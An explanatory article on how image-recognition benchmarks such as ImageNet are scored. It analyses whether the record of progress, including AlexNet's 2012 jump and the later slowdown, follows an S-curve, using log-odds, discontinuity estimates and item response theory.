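# S-curves and sudden crossings in computer vision benchmark progress

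## How progress in image recognition is measured

Image recognition is the use of computers to name what a picture shows. Researchers in computer vision, the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with images, measure progress by comparing systems year after year on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test images with a scoring rule. On several benchmarks, the best score stayed low at first, rose fast, passed a human reference score and then flattened out, forming a stretched S when plotted against time. Some of that shape may come from the systems and some from the arithmetic of test scores, and telling the two apart requires knowing how the scores are produced.

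### The tests

A benchmark has four parts, according to Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*: a problem, a dataset split into a training part and a test part, a scoring rule and a public ranking. In image classification the problem is to pick the right class for a picture from a fixed list. The system learns from the training images, which come with their correct labels, and then has to label the test images. Its error is the average over the test set,

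$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big),$$

where N is the number of test images, f(x_i) is the system's answer to image i, y_i is the correct label, and ℓ is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one.

Images are split into training and test sets because a system could memorise its training images and still fail on every new one. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends. It works only if the test images are independent random draws from the kind of picture one cares about, there are enough of them, and nobody uses them to build the system. The last condition weakens over time, because researchers who reuse a test set for years will keep the designs that happened to do well on it.

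Contest organisers therefore hide the test labels. *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, by Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, describes how teams in the PASCAL VOC contest sent their answers to an evaluation server, with one entry per method. The ImageNet contest worked similarly, although its organisers later released the 2010 test labels. Older and smaller sets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10 rely on trust, because anyone who downloads them also gets the test labels.

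Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss a 2019 experiment that tested whether reusing the same test set distorts scores. Recht and colleagues collected a new ImageNet test set using the original procedure. Existing systems did about 11–14% worse on the new images, but their order stayed the same. If years of tuning to the old test had caused the drop, it should have been larger for the newer and more accurate systems, but it was smaller. Recht and colleagues therefore attributed it to subtle differences in how they had gathered the pictures. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which systems are better, but not about the error rate on images in general. A rising record is therefore decent evidence of improvement, but a score of 90% is poor evidence that a system will get 90% of someone's own photographs right.

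Four datasets matter most for what follows.

- MNIST, from 1994, consists of small grey images of handwritten digits in ten classes, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. LeCun, Cortes and Burges, in *The MNIST Database*, took care that no writer appears in both parts.
- CIFAR-10, from 2009, has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs in colour, each only 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as frog, ship and truck. The classes do not overlap. Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, notes that pickups count neither as automobiles nor as trucks.
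- PASCAL VOC was a yearly contest, set up in 2005 and last held in 2012, in which systems had to find objects as well as name them. Its final edition had 20 everyday classes and supplied 11,540 images for training and tuning, with 31,561 labelled objects in them.
- ImageNet is a database of some 14 million images, but as a benchmark the name usually means the subset behind a contest that began in 2010. That subset has 1,000 classes (120 of them breeds of dog) and, since 2012, 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images for tuning and 100,000 test images.

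### Scoring an image

Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which a system's single guess is correct. Top-5 error is the share for which the correct label is not among the system's five guesses. ImageNet's organisers had a practical reason to allow five, as Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, explain. With more than a million pictures they could afford only one label for each, and plenty of pictures show more than one thing. Take a photograph of a strawberry next to an apple, with "strawberry" as its label. A system answers, best guess first: apple, strawberry, fig, lemon, orange. Under top-1 scoring that is a mistake. Under top-5 scoring it is correct, because the rule takes the best of the five:

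$$\text{top-5 error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{j}\, d_{ij},$$

with d_ij equal to 0 if guess j matches the label of image i and 1 if it does not.

The organisers also tried a third measure, which gave a smaller penalty for mistaking one breed of dog for another than for mistaking a dog for a container ship. All three measures ranked the entries in the same order, so from 2012 the organisers kept only top-5, the simplest.

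The top-5 rule is generous and sometimes gives odd results. Freiesleben and Zezulka imagine a photograph of a dog in a street, labelled "miniature schnauzer". A system that guesses this breed along with a tiger, a shovel and other unrelated labels is scored as correct, while one that guesses two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier and a street sign is scored as wrong. With 1,000 classes, random guessing also gives 0.1% top-1 accuracy but 0.5% top-5 accuracy. A top-5 figure from one paper therefore cannot be compared on the same graph with a top-1 figure from another.

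Object detection needs a more elaborate score because the system has to draw a box around each object and name it. Under the PASCAL rule, a box is correct if its overlap with the true box is more than half of the total area the two boxes cover. Duplicates count as errors, so five boxes on one dog count as one correct detection and four false positives. The system gives each box a confidence value, and the scorer goes through the boxes from most to least confident, calculating precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and recall (the share of all real objects found so far) at each step. Average precision is precision averaged over the levels of recall, and mean average precision, or mAP, is the mean of average precision over all the classes.

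Suppose the test images contain two dogs, and a detector returns three "dog" boxes. Ranked from most to least confident, the first and third boxes are right and the second is wrong. The detector finds the first dog at a precision of 1/1 and the second at 2/3, so its average precision for dogs is (1 + 2/3)/2, or about 83%. It found both dogs, so an mAP of 83% does not mean that a system finds 83% of objects.

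The half-overlap threshold is a choice. Russakovsky and colleagues give the example of a 10-by-10-pixel object inside a predicted 20-by-20-pixel box. The box is off by about five pixels in each dimension, which is no worse than a typical human annotator, but it fails because the overlap is only 100/400, or 25%. They loosened the rule for small objects in ImageNet's detection contest so that such a box would pass.

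### From scores to a record curve

A record curve is the best score reported so far on a benchmark, plotted against time. To draw one, a researcher collects published results, sorts them by date and keeps only those that beat all earlier ones. In the table of results on the MNIST page, for example, an entry from 2006 has an error of 0.39%. One from 2007 has 0.54%, which is worse, so the curve stays flat. The next improvement is from 2010, at 0.35%. The curve moves in steps and can never get worse, even if the average system does.

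The last improvement, from 0.39% to 0.35%, is a difference of only four mistakes (39 versus 35) on 10,000 test digits. If the test digits are a random sample, chance alone would typically move either count by about six. A new best score late in a benchmark's history may therefore mean very little. *Cold Case* (2019), a study of how the MNIST data came about, mentions the small test set as a known cause of concern.

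A record curve can also mislead because the test itself often changed. PASCAL's organisers released an entirely new dataset every year up to 2008 and from 2009 added new images to the old ones. In 2010 they also changed how they calculated average precision, because Everingham and colleagues found that the old method, which sampled precision at eleven fixed levels of recall, was too crude to separate the weaker methods. ImageNet's organisers replaced 321 of the 1,000 classes in 2011 and another 90 in 2012, when they added more dog breeds, and left the list alone after that. Any ImageNet curve that starts in 2010 therefore joins results from three slightly different tests. PASCAL also ran separate competitions for entrants who used only the supplied images and for those who used outside data, so a curve that takes the best results from both mixes the effect of better methods with that of more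 data.

### The logistic curve and log-odds

The usual formula for an S-curve is the logistic function,

$$\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

which runs from 0 (for very negative x) to 1 (for large x). To fit it to a benchmark one writes the score at time t as σ(k(t − t₀)), where t₀ is the date of the midpoint and k sets the steepness. If the score starts from a guessing level F and cannot rise above some level C, the formula becomes F + (C − F)·σ(k(t − t₀)).

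The slope of σ at any point is σ(1 − σ). It is greatest at the inflection point, σ = 1/2, where it equals 1/4. Growth speeds up before this point and slows down after it. Far to the left the curve is close to exponential growth, and far to the right the remaining gap to the top shrinks exponentially, as a mirror image of the start. The same formula, with the same k, applies on both sides of the inflection point, so the slowdown doesn't come from any change there.

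Log-odds make this easier to see. For an accuracy p, the odds are p/(1 − p), the number of right answers for each wrong one, and the log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)). This is the inverse of the logistic function, so it turns a logistic curve from 0 to 100% into a straight line of slope k. Three accuracies show what it does to the scale:

| Accuracy | Right answers per wrong one | Log-odds | Gain over the row above |
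|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | – |
| 90% | 9 | 2.20 | 40 points |
| 99% | 99 | 4.60 | 9 points |

The two steps in log-odds are nearly the same size, 2.20 and 2.40, but in percentage points the first is more than four times the second. An exactly equal second step would end at 98.8%, and a third step of 2.20 would add only about one more percentage point. A system that improved at a steady pace in log-odds would therefore appear, on a percentage graph, to improve quickly and then slow down.

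Treating log-odds as the natural scale for progress is a convenient assumption. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, build it into a model that places many AI systems and tests on a single scale. A system's score on a test is σ(α(C − D)), where C is the system's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α reflects how widely the difficulty of the questions varies. They say they chose the simplest form that might work.

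### Three claims about the shape

A claim that progress on a benchmark "follows an S-curve" or "came suddenly" may mean any of three things, and evidence for one may not support another.

One claim is that benchmark scores follow an S-curve over time. Showing this requires dated best scores on an unchanged test, covering the slow start, the steep middle and the flat end. If the claim is true, the scores should fall near a straight line over time when converted to log-odds with the right floor and ceiling. Many records are inadequate because they lack the slow start, as happens when researchers introduce a test on which systems already score 70%. Many different flattening curves can fit the scores that remain.

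A separate claim is that the score follows an S-curve in computing power, with the logarithm of the computation used to train each system on the horizontal axis instead of the date. The cleanest data come from training one method at many sizes with everything else held fixed. Outside vision, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) examined the score a language model can reach, after further training, from a given initial computation budget. A saturating S-curve in the logarithm of that budget described the attainable scores well. On data unlike those used for the fit, its calibration error was 2.2%, compared with 3.6% for a baseline that ignored computation.

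Ho and colleagues remark that scores on AI benchmarks tend to look roughly S-shaped whether plotted against time or training computation. This is expected if training computation grows by a steady factor each year, because its logarithm then rises linearly with time. But if training budgets stopped growing, scores could level off over time well below the test's maximum, while the curve against computation stayed unchanged. If algorithms improved while budgets stayed fixed, scores would rise over the years without any increase in training computation.

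The remaining claim, that the score jumped over a line, is also ambiguous. A threshold crossing occurs when a score passes a chosen line in a time that is short compared with the whole record. The line is often a human baseline, the score of particular people on the same test. Showing a crossing requires only a line and dated scores on either side of it, so even a smooth curve can produce one. A logistic curve that gains one unit of log-odds a year takes about nine years to climb from 1% to 99%, but only ten months of that to go from 40% to 60%. It would therefore cross a line at 50% quickly, with no break in the trend.

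A discontinuity is a jump above the earlier trend. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, the research group AI Impacts measures the size of a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have produced the same gain. Its example is a 2007 jump in computer chess, equal to a little over five years of progress. In vision, the usual candidate is AlexNet's 2012 ImageNet win. AlexNet is a convolutional network, a neural network that applies the same small learned filters across an image. Showing a discontinuity requires enough scores from before the jump to establish a trend, and AI Impacts acknowledges that it uses judgment in extending that trend.

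How fast progress appears depends on the scale used to measure it. If the best accuracy on a benchmark rises from 88% to 90% in one year and to 98% in the next, the second year's gain is four times the first year's in percentage points and about eight times in log-odds.

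## The ImageNet record, 2010 to today

The ImageNet contest ran every year from 2010 to 2017, and the winning top-5 error fell from 28.2% to 2.25%. Park, Liu and colleagues (2017) plotted the eight winning errors as one series in *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017*, which presented the last contest's results. The table below gives the same series to more decimal places, for systems that trained only on the supplied images. The figures up to 2014 come from Russakovsky and colleagues, the 2015 figure from *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, and the 2016 and 2017 figures from ImageNet's published results for those years. The two right-hand columns are calculated from unrounded values.

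| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Fall in points | Log-odds of accuracy | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and University of Illinois | 28.2% | – | 0.93 | – |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | 25.8% | 2.4 | 1.06 | 0.12 |
| 2012 | University of Toronto (AlexNet) | 16.42% | 9.4 | 1.63 | 0.57 |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.74% | 4.7 | 2.02 | 0.39 |
| 2014 | Google (GoogLeNet) | 6.66% | 5.1 | 2.64 | 0.62 |
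| 2015 | Microsoft (ResNet) | 3.57% | 3.1 | 3.30 | 0.66 |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 2.99% | 0.6 | 3.48 | 0.18 |
| 2017 | WMW | 2.25% | 0.7 | 3.77 | 0.29 |

The first two rows come from slightly different tests because the classes changed in the early years. The data stayed the same from 2012 on, as ImageNet (2016) confirmed when it announced that year's contest. The last six results therefore share one test, which is a better basis for a record curve than most benchmarks offer.

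Sampling noise is small at this scale. Russakovsky and colleagues estimated it by randomly drawing tens of thousands of new test sets from the original and rescoring each system on them. In 99.9% of the draws, AlexNet's error was between 16.0% and 16.8%, and the runner-up's was between 25.7% and 26.7%. By 2016 the top teams were much closer together, with the best three at 2.99%, 3.03% and 3.04%. First and second place were 40 images apart, while chance alone would typically move either team's error count by about 54. The order of the teams that year could easily be due to chance, but the drop of almost 600 errors from the 2015 winner is too large for sampling noise to explain.

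Outside data has had a limited effect on this record. The AlexNet team also submitted an entry that used extra pictures and reached 15.3% error, and Clarifai did the same in 2013 with 11.2%. In 2014 and 2017, the best entries with outside data did worse than the winners that used none.

Most winning entries averaged several networks, so the table overstates what one network could do. Clarifai's best single network in 2013, for instance, had an error of 12.5%, and averaging several reduced this to 11.7%.

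### What happened in 2012

Before AlexNet, the leading entries worked in stages, most of which people had designed by hand. Oxford's 2012 entry, which its team described in ImageNet (2012), is typical. The program measured edges and colours in many small patches of the picture, using formulas that researchers had written. It then condensed the patches into a Fisher vector, a list of well over 100,000 numbers that records how the picture's patches differ from ordinary ones. Only the last stage, a separate linear classifier for each class, learned from the labels.

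AlexNet learned the whole path from raw pixel values to class names. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton entered it under the team name SuperVision. It had 60 million adjustable parameters in five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, and it trained for about a week on two graphics processors. The winning entry averaged five such networks. (Why this became possible in 2012 is a question about computing power, data and algorithms, for a later section.)

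The runner-up, a team from the University of Tokyo using weighted sums of classifiers on four kinds of Fisher vector, had an error of 26.2%. Oxford and Xerox followed at 27.0% and 27.1%. No team had an error between 16.4% and 26.2%. AlexNet also beat the runner-up on nearly all categories, according to ImageNet's analysis of that year's contest.

The older methods probably improved more than a comparison with the 2011 winner's 25.8% error suggests, because the 2012 test looks harder. Xerox reported that better training had improved its results by about 2% on the validation images, yet its contest error rose from 25.8% to 27.1%. The University of Amsterdam reported an error about 8% lower than its 2011 system's on the validation images, but its contest error fell by less than 5%, from 31.0% to 29.6%. If both teams meant relative reductions, an unchanged system's error would have risen by one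 or two percentage points between the 2011 classes and the 2012 ones. This is only weak evidence, since both teams may have changed other things too, but it fits with the extra dog breeds in the 2012 test.

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) also ran their method on the 2010 test, which allows a comparison on fixed classes. The abstract of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* gives a top-5 error of 18.9%, against 28.2% for the 2010 winner. This gap of 9.3 points is almost the same as the one in the contest record, so the change of classes did not cause the drop.

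The older methods improved the following year, on the same test images. In ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* (2013), the best entry that its team described as a traditional pipeline, from the National University of Singapore, had an error of 22.4%, nearly four points lower than the 2012 runner-up. At that pace, traditional methods would have reached AlexNet's 16.4% in about 2015, which suggests that AlexNet was about three years early. This estimate is weak because it rests on one year's change, and the Singapore team had not entered ImageNet in 2012, so part of the apparent progress may just reflect a strong new team.

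### AI Impacts' calculation

A similar range comes out of AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, which applies the group's measure of discontinuities to the 2012 result. The method, set out in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, compares a new result with the one expected by that date. One year's worth of progress was due in 2012 anyway, so it has to come off:

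$$\text{years early} = \frac{T(e_{2012}) - T(e_{2011})}{T(e_{2011}) - T(e_{2010})} - 1.$$

Here e is the winning error in each year, and T is the scale on which one assumes that progress was linear.

The choice of T affects the result. AI Impacts considered a straight line in the raw error implausible, since cutting the error from 50% to 49% should be easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. It therefore also tried the logarithm of the error, where every halving counts the same, and the inverse of the error, where each halving counts twice as much as the last. The first three rows below rework these calculations from the contest errors. The last row repeats the calculation in log-odds, which AI Impacts did not use.

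| Scale | Gain 2010–2011 | Gain 2011–2012 | Ratio | Years early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error, in points | 2.4 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Log (base 2) of error | 0.128 | 0.654 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| Inverse of error | 0.330 | 2.222 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Log-odds of accuracy | 0.122 | 0.572 | 4.7 | 3.7 |

The first three rows round to the 3, 4 and 6 years that AI Impacts reports. All three are below ten years, the minimum for what AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* calls a "moderate" discontinuity.

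The arithmetic is correct, but the trend is based on only two points. AI Impacts acknowledges this, calling the shape of the curve before AlexNet "entirely ambiguous". The estimate is fragile, because the change of classes between the two contests could easily have moved the result by a percentage point. The inverse-error estimate would be about 4 years if the 2010 winner's error had been 29.2% instead of 28.2%, and about 10 years if it had been 27.2%, which would make AlexNet a moderate discontinuity.

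The two points also come from different teams and very different fields of competitors. Eleven teams took part in 2010 and only four in 2011. NEC, which had won the first contest by more than five points, did not return. Xerox cut its own error by 7.8 points between the contests, from 33.6% to 25.8%, but the record improved by only 2.4 points because NEC had already reached 28.2% in 2010. The older methods were probably not improving by 7.8 points a year, since no one using them kept up that pace at the front of the field in 2012. If they had been, AlexNet was hardly early. Still, "three to six years" describes only the spread across scales and leaves out the much larger uncertainty about the rate.

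### A jump or a change of slope

The results after 2012 are more informative than the two before it. The gain in log-odds was 0.57 in 2012 and averaged 0.56 a year over the next three years. On this scale, the year of AlexNet was typical of the period it began, and both 2014 and 2015 brought more progress.

Progress was faster after AlexNet than before it. The winning error in 2015 was 3.57%, but it would have been about 12% if the log-odds had continued to rise by 0.12 a year after 2012. AlexNet put the record a little under four years ahead of the earlier trend, and by 2015 that lead had grown to about fourteen years.

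The localisation task in the same contest, in which a system had to draw a box around the object as well as name it, had a more isolated leap than any in the classification record. The winning errors from 2011 to 2017 were 42.5%, 34.2%, 29.9%, 25.3%, 9.0%, 7.7% and 6.2%. In log-odds, the gain was about 0.35 in 2012 and 0.2 in each of the next two years. It jumped to 1.2 in 2015, three years after AlexNet, then returned to about 0.2 a year.

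This reading depends somewhat on the scale. In percentage points, the error rate fell almost twice as much in 2012 as in any other year. But AlexNet, the 2012 winner, removed 36% of the previous year's errors, while the 2014 winner removed 43% and the 2015 winner 46%. Measured by the inverse of the error rate, 2012 brought the smallest gain of any year after 2011. AI Impacts found the largest discontinuity on this same scale because its calculation compares AlexNet only with earlier results.

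There is nevertheless a good case for calling 2012 a jump. The winner beat the runner-up, a different kind of system, by nearly ten points on the same images in the same year, and that comparison doesn't depend on a trend line. If the new classes made the 2012 test one or two points harder, the true gain that year was about 0.62 to 0.67 in log-odds, about equal to the gains in the best later years. Yearly results also can't distinguish a sudden breakthrough from steady improvement over the preceding twelve months.

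Progress after 2012 was also less smooth than the averages suggest. The gain in 2013 was only 0.39, and a different team won each year with a new design. AlexNet had eight layers of adjustable parameters, Oxford's 2014 networks up to 19, and the 2015 winner up to 152. The apparent slope may be a series of smaller jumps, each of which would have seemed sudden to that year's competitors.

Russakovsky and colleagues call the 2012 win "the major breakthrough" and, a few pages later, describe a "steady reduction of error every year". The two descriptions are compatible because AlexNet was a jump to a new method, equal to perhaps three years of work on the old one, and the new method then improved several times faster than the old one had. By 2015, the faster improvement had contributed more than the initial jump. The estimate of the old pace, 0.12 a year, is weak because it comes from a single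 interval, but even the older methods' 2013 improvement, on an unchanged test, was only about 0.21, compared with 0.56 a year for the new method.

### The field changes methods

Participation grew quickly, which helped sustain the faster pace. Twenty-four teams entered the 2013 contest, more than the 21 in the previous three contests combined, and 36 entered in 2014. Because a team could submit several entries, Park and colleagues counted entries across all tasks. They found 29 in 2012, 81 in 2013, 123 in 2014, and a peak of 172 in 2016, before a drop to 115 in the final year.

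Russakovsky and colleagues report that the vast majority of 2013 entries used deep convolutional networks, as did almost all teams in 2014. Traditional methods had already largely disappeared from the top of the 2013 rankings. Singapore's traditional pipeline came 35th of 59 classification entries, and nine teams beat the 16.4% error rate that had won by a wide margin in 2012.

Some of those entries are close to controlled comparisons. A team from Berkeley rebuilt AlexNet from its description, leaving out one step that varied the colours of the training pictures, and reached 19.2% error with a single network. A second group could therefore get most of the improvement by following the description, which rules out a lucky entry or an undisclosed trick. Oxford submitted both kinds of system in the same year, a convolutional network at 17.7% and a "deep Fisher network" at 23.1%. Simonyan, Vedaldi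 and Zisserman had built the deep Fisher network by stacking Fisher vectors in several layers, to test how much of the convolutional networks' advantage came from depth. Stacking improved markedly on ordinary Fisher vectors, but the error was still more than five points higher than the convolutional network's. Combining Oxford's two systems lowered the error to 15.2%, so the Fisher vectors still held some information that the convolutional network did not capture.

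Several teams that entered convolutional networks in 2013 still had error rates of 25% or 26%, about the same as the best traditional system the year before. The record curve leaves out these entries because it shows only the best result. With 81 attempts instead of 29, that result would tend to be better even if the typical team had learned nothing. It is hard to tell from the results alone how much of the faster pace after 2012 came from better ideas and how much from more people trying them. The two causes are also linked, because AlexNet's win drew more people in.

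### Top-1 accuracy since the contest

The classification contest ended in 2017. Researchers still use ImageNet, but they now mostly report top-1 accuracy on the 50,000 validation images, whose labels are public. These results cannot simply be joined to the contest results because they use a different measure and different images, and usually come from a single network instead of an average of several.

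The same system can have a much higher top-1 error than top-5 error. On the 2010 test, Krizhevsky and colleagues reported a top-5 error of 18.9% and a top-1 error of 39.7%. Andrew Howard, who entered the 2013 contest on his own, reported 14.1% and 34.6% on the validation images. In both cases, when the first guess was wrong, the correct label was among the other four guesses more than half the time. Top-1 accuracy therefore still has much more room to improve when top-5 accuracy is approaching its limit.

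*MAPS* (2026), a study that probes vision models with artificial 3D scenes, lists the validation accuracy of 20 published networks, and these figures can extend the record. The top-1 figures below are for networks trained only on the contest's 1.28 million training images. The last figure comes from *A2Mamba* (2025), which introduces an image model that combines attention (which lets each part of a picture draw on every other part) with a method borrowed from sequence processing.

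| Network | Year introduced | Top-1 accuracy | Log-odds | Gain per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 56.5% | 0.26 | – |
| ResNet-101 | 2015 | 77.4% | 1.23 | 0.32 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 2022 | 84.1% | 1.66 | 0.06 |
| A2Mamba-L | 2025 | 86.7% | 1.87 | 0.07 |

These milestones may not form a true record curve, since other networks may have scored higher at each date, but the slowdown is so large that this hardly matters. Between 2012 and 2015, top-1 accuracy rose by about seven percentage points a year. Over the next ten years it rose by less than one point a year, and the yearly gain in log-odds fell to about a fifth of what it had been. Because the slowdown also appears in log-odds, it is clearly not just an effect of the percentage scale. A later section covers its causes.

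Recent gains are small, and much of them comes from details of the set-up. A2Mamba-L reached 86.1% on 224×224-pixel images, and 86.7% after 30 more passes through the training data at 384×384 pixels. The different sizes of A2Mamba led the nearest comparable models by 0.4 to 0.7 points, so the extra training on larger images added about as much as the new design. On 50,000 images, scores in this range have a standard error of about 0.15 points.

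The 86.7% is the best result in that paper's own comparison, but it may not be the best overall for this amount of data. Models first trained on much larger outside image collections had reached about 91% by 2022, though part of that lead comes from the extra data.

### Which parts of an S-curve the record contains

The ImageNet record starts at a top-5 accuracy of 71.8%, well past the midpoint of a logistic curve from 0 to 100%. Progress along a single such curve would have been slowing from the first contest onwards, but the gain rose from 2.4 points in 2011 to 9.4 in 2012. A curve with a lower ceiling would also have been slowing, because its midpoint would be lower too. The acceleration that makes the ImageNet curve look like an S therefore came from a change in the systems, not from the shape of the scoring scale.

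The log-odds column also shows that a single logistic curve doesn't fit the whole record. Such a curve would give equal gains every year, but the record has at least three different rates: 0.12 at the start, an average of 0.56 a year from 2011 to 2015, and 0.24 a year from 2015 to 2017. The 2011 to 2015 section is reasonably straight. A line between the results for those two years implies errors of 16.6%, 10.2% and 6.1% for 2012, 2013 and 2014, and the winners had 16.4%, 11.7% and 6.7%. The 2013 miss is several times larger than sampling noise can explain, but the line is still a good summary of the four years.

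The ImageNet record has no slow start of the kind an S-curve would show. No winner ever scored between the guessing level and 70%. The teams of 2010 had already developed their methods on earlier, smaller collections such as PASCAL VOC. Some 2010 entries had errors of 45% to 79%, but they can't serve as the lower part of the curve, because they were weaker systems from the same year and don't show how the best score had changed before then. The flat-looking segment at the left of the usual chart is a single interval between two contests with different classes.

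In its later years, progress in the top-5 record slows without stopping. The winning error fell below the usual human reference score of 5.1% between the 2014 and 2015 contests, and the pace dropped right afterwards. But the gain in 2017, the contest's final year, was larger than the one in 2016, and the 2017 winner made a quarter fewer errors than the previous winner. Two slow years could be the start of a plateau or a lull like the one in 2013. The top-1 figures show that the slowdown lasted, at least for networks trained on the contest's own images, though scores were still rising slowly in 2025. They don't show where the ceiling is, because a curve levelling off at 88% and one levelling off at 95% could both pass close to the four accuracies in the table.

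## Why percentage scores trace an S-curve

A system's percentage score on a test can follow an S-curve even if the system improves at a steady pace. The score is the share of questions answered correctly, so it rises fastest as the system passes the level of difficulty where the test has the most questions.

Give every question a difficulty b and every system a capability C, both numbers on the same scale. Suppose that a system answers a question correctly if C is greater than b, and otherwise fails. Its score is then

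$$\text{score}(C) = \frac{\text{number of questions with } b_i < C}{N},$$

where N is the number of questions. Each time C passes the difficulty of another question, the score goes up by 1/N. The slope of the curve at any point is therefore the density of questions at that difficulty. If most questions sit near the middle of the range, the score rises slowly, then fast, then slowly again.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions whose difficulties follow a bell curve, and a system's ability rises by one standard deviation of difficulty every year. The system starts three standard deviations below the average question and can answer one of the 1,000. Over the next six years, it becomes able to answer about 21, 136, 341, 341, 136 and 21 more. Its ability rises at the same rate throughout, but the yearly gain in correct answers grows and then shrinks because most questions are close to average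 difficulty.

Each success is a sudden crossing, in which the system goes from failing a question to answering it correctly. The overall score rises smoothly because the crossings happen at different times. On ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, a single crossing moves the score by 0.002 percentage points.

The S-shape depends on the benchmark having more questions of medium difficulty than very easy or very hard ones. If questions were spread evenly across all difficulties, the score would rise in a straight line with a sharp corner at each end. If all questions were equally hard, it would jump from 0 to 100% in one step. A concentration at medium difficulty is plausible for photographs if their difficulty is the sum of many small hindrances, such as blur, odd lighting, or a leg hidden behind a sofa, but it isn't guaranteed.

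### Questions without a sharp threshold

Real systems are less tidy than this. Two training runs of the same network will disagree about some images, so it makes more sense to speak of a system's chance of getting a question right. Item response theory, a set of statistical models from educational testing, does this. Its simplest version, as *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) sets it out, is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(C-b)}}.$$

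The chance is 50% when capability equals difficulty and 88% when capability is two units higher. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) applies a fuller version to AI systems, with a discrimination parameter that sets how steeply the chance rises with capability. When discrimination is very high, the curve is again close to a sharp threshold.

The test score is now the average of these chances over all the questions. Recht and colleagues, who rebuilt ImageNet's test set, worked out the result for images in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They assumed that difficulties follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s, and that the chance of a right answer is Φ(C − b). Here Φ is the cumulative bell curve, an S-curve that looks much like the logistic. This amounts to saying that a system gets an image right if its capability exceeds the difficulty plus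 some random noise of standard deviation 1. Difficulty and noise are both bell curves, so their sum is one too, and their variances add up:

$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{C-m}{\sqrt{s^2+1}}\right).$$

The s² comes from the spread of difficulties and the 1 from the noise on each question. The score depends only on their sum, so it cannot show by itself whether systems learn each question abruptly or gradually. If all questions are equally hard (s = 0), going from 10% to 90% still takes 2.6 units of capability. With s = 3, it takes 8.1.

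On some real tests, s is close to 0. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that question difficulties on two language tests, BoolQ and HellaSwag, have standard deviations of only 0.19 and 0.29, and that the questions also discriminate poorly between models. The difficulties on tests like these vary too little to produce much of the S-curve, so most of it must come from gradual improvement on each question.

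Some evidence supports using the formula for ImageNet. It implies that systems' accuracies on one test set, plotted against their accuracies on another, should lie on a straight line once both are converted with the inverse of Φ (the probit scale), because a system's two results depend on the same C. For networks with accuracies from 21% to 83%, results on the old and new ImageNet test sets fit a line better on this scale than in plain percentages. But *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* warns against treating the model as the true explanation, and notes that other S-shaped functions would work as well as Φ.

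All of this assumes that images have an order of difficulty that different systems share. Huang, Ojha and colleagues tested this assumption in *Do Vision Models Develop Human-Like Progressive Difficulty Understanding?* (2025), using 36,000 pictures of 100 ImageNet classes. They used an image generator to make the pictures in sets of three, such as a golden retriever in full view, one partly hidden and one mostly hidden. A system's results fit the order if it never misses an easier picture in a set but gets a harder one right. For most of the classifiers tested, this was true of 80–90% of the sets.

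This result supports an order of difficulty on average, which is all the item response model requires, but not a sharp threshold for each picture. Even a classifier whose mistakes fall at random within each difficulty level would respect the order in about 87% of the sets if it got 95% of the easy pictures right, 85% of the medium ones and 60% of the hard ones.

### Clusters, gaps and long tails

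Difficulties need not form a single hump. Suppose half the questions have a difficulty of −5 and the other half +5, and each follows the simple item response formula:

| Capability | −7 | −5 | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 6% | 25% | 44% | 49% | 51% | 56% | 75% | 94% |

The curve consists of two S-curves, one on top of the other. Two units of capability add 19 points near each cluster, but less than two points between −1 and 1. Someone looking at the scores during this plateau would probably conclude that the field had stalled, even though capability was rising as fast as before.

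ImageNet may have a version of this problem. In *Trivial or impossible* (2021), Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues trained 13 variants of one network, with an average accuracy of 69%, and compared their answers on each validation image. All 13 were right on 48.2% of the images, and all 13 were wrong on 14.3%. If every image were equally hard and the networks erred independently, all 13 would be right on less than 1%. The pattern also held for 11 radically different models: 46.0% of images were "trivial" (missed by at most one model) and 11.5% were "impossible" (classified correctly by at most one). Wrong labels, which limit the highest possible score, accounted for only a minor part of the impossible group.

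Meding and colleagues call this dichotomous difficulty, but their data also fit a difficulty distribution with a single broad hump. All 13 variants scored between 66% and 71%, a narrow range of capability. Much easier images therefore look trivial and much harder ones look impossible, even if difficulty varies smoothly between them. Meding and colleagues acknowledge that the shares of trivial and impossible images would change with more accurate networks. A real gap in difficulty would produce a plateau in scores over time, and nothing in the ImageNet record up to 2015 looks like one.

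When they removed the trivial and impossible images, leaving only the middle group, agreement between models fell sharply, in many cases almost to chance level. So the models roughly agreed on which images were harder across the whole test, but agreed little within the middle group. This again favours the view that a model's chance of getting an image right rises gradually rather than jumping at a sharp threshold.

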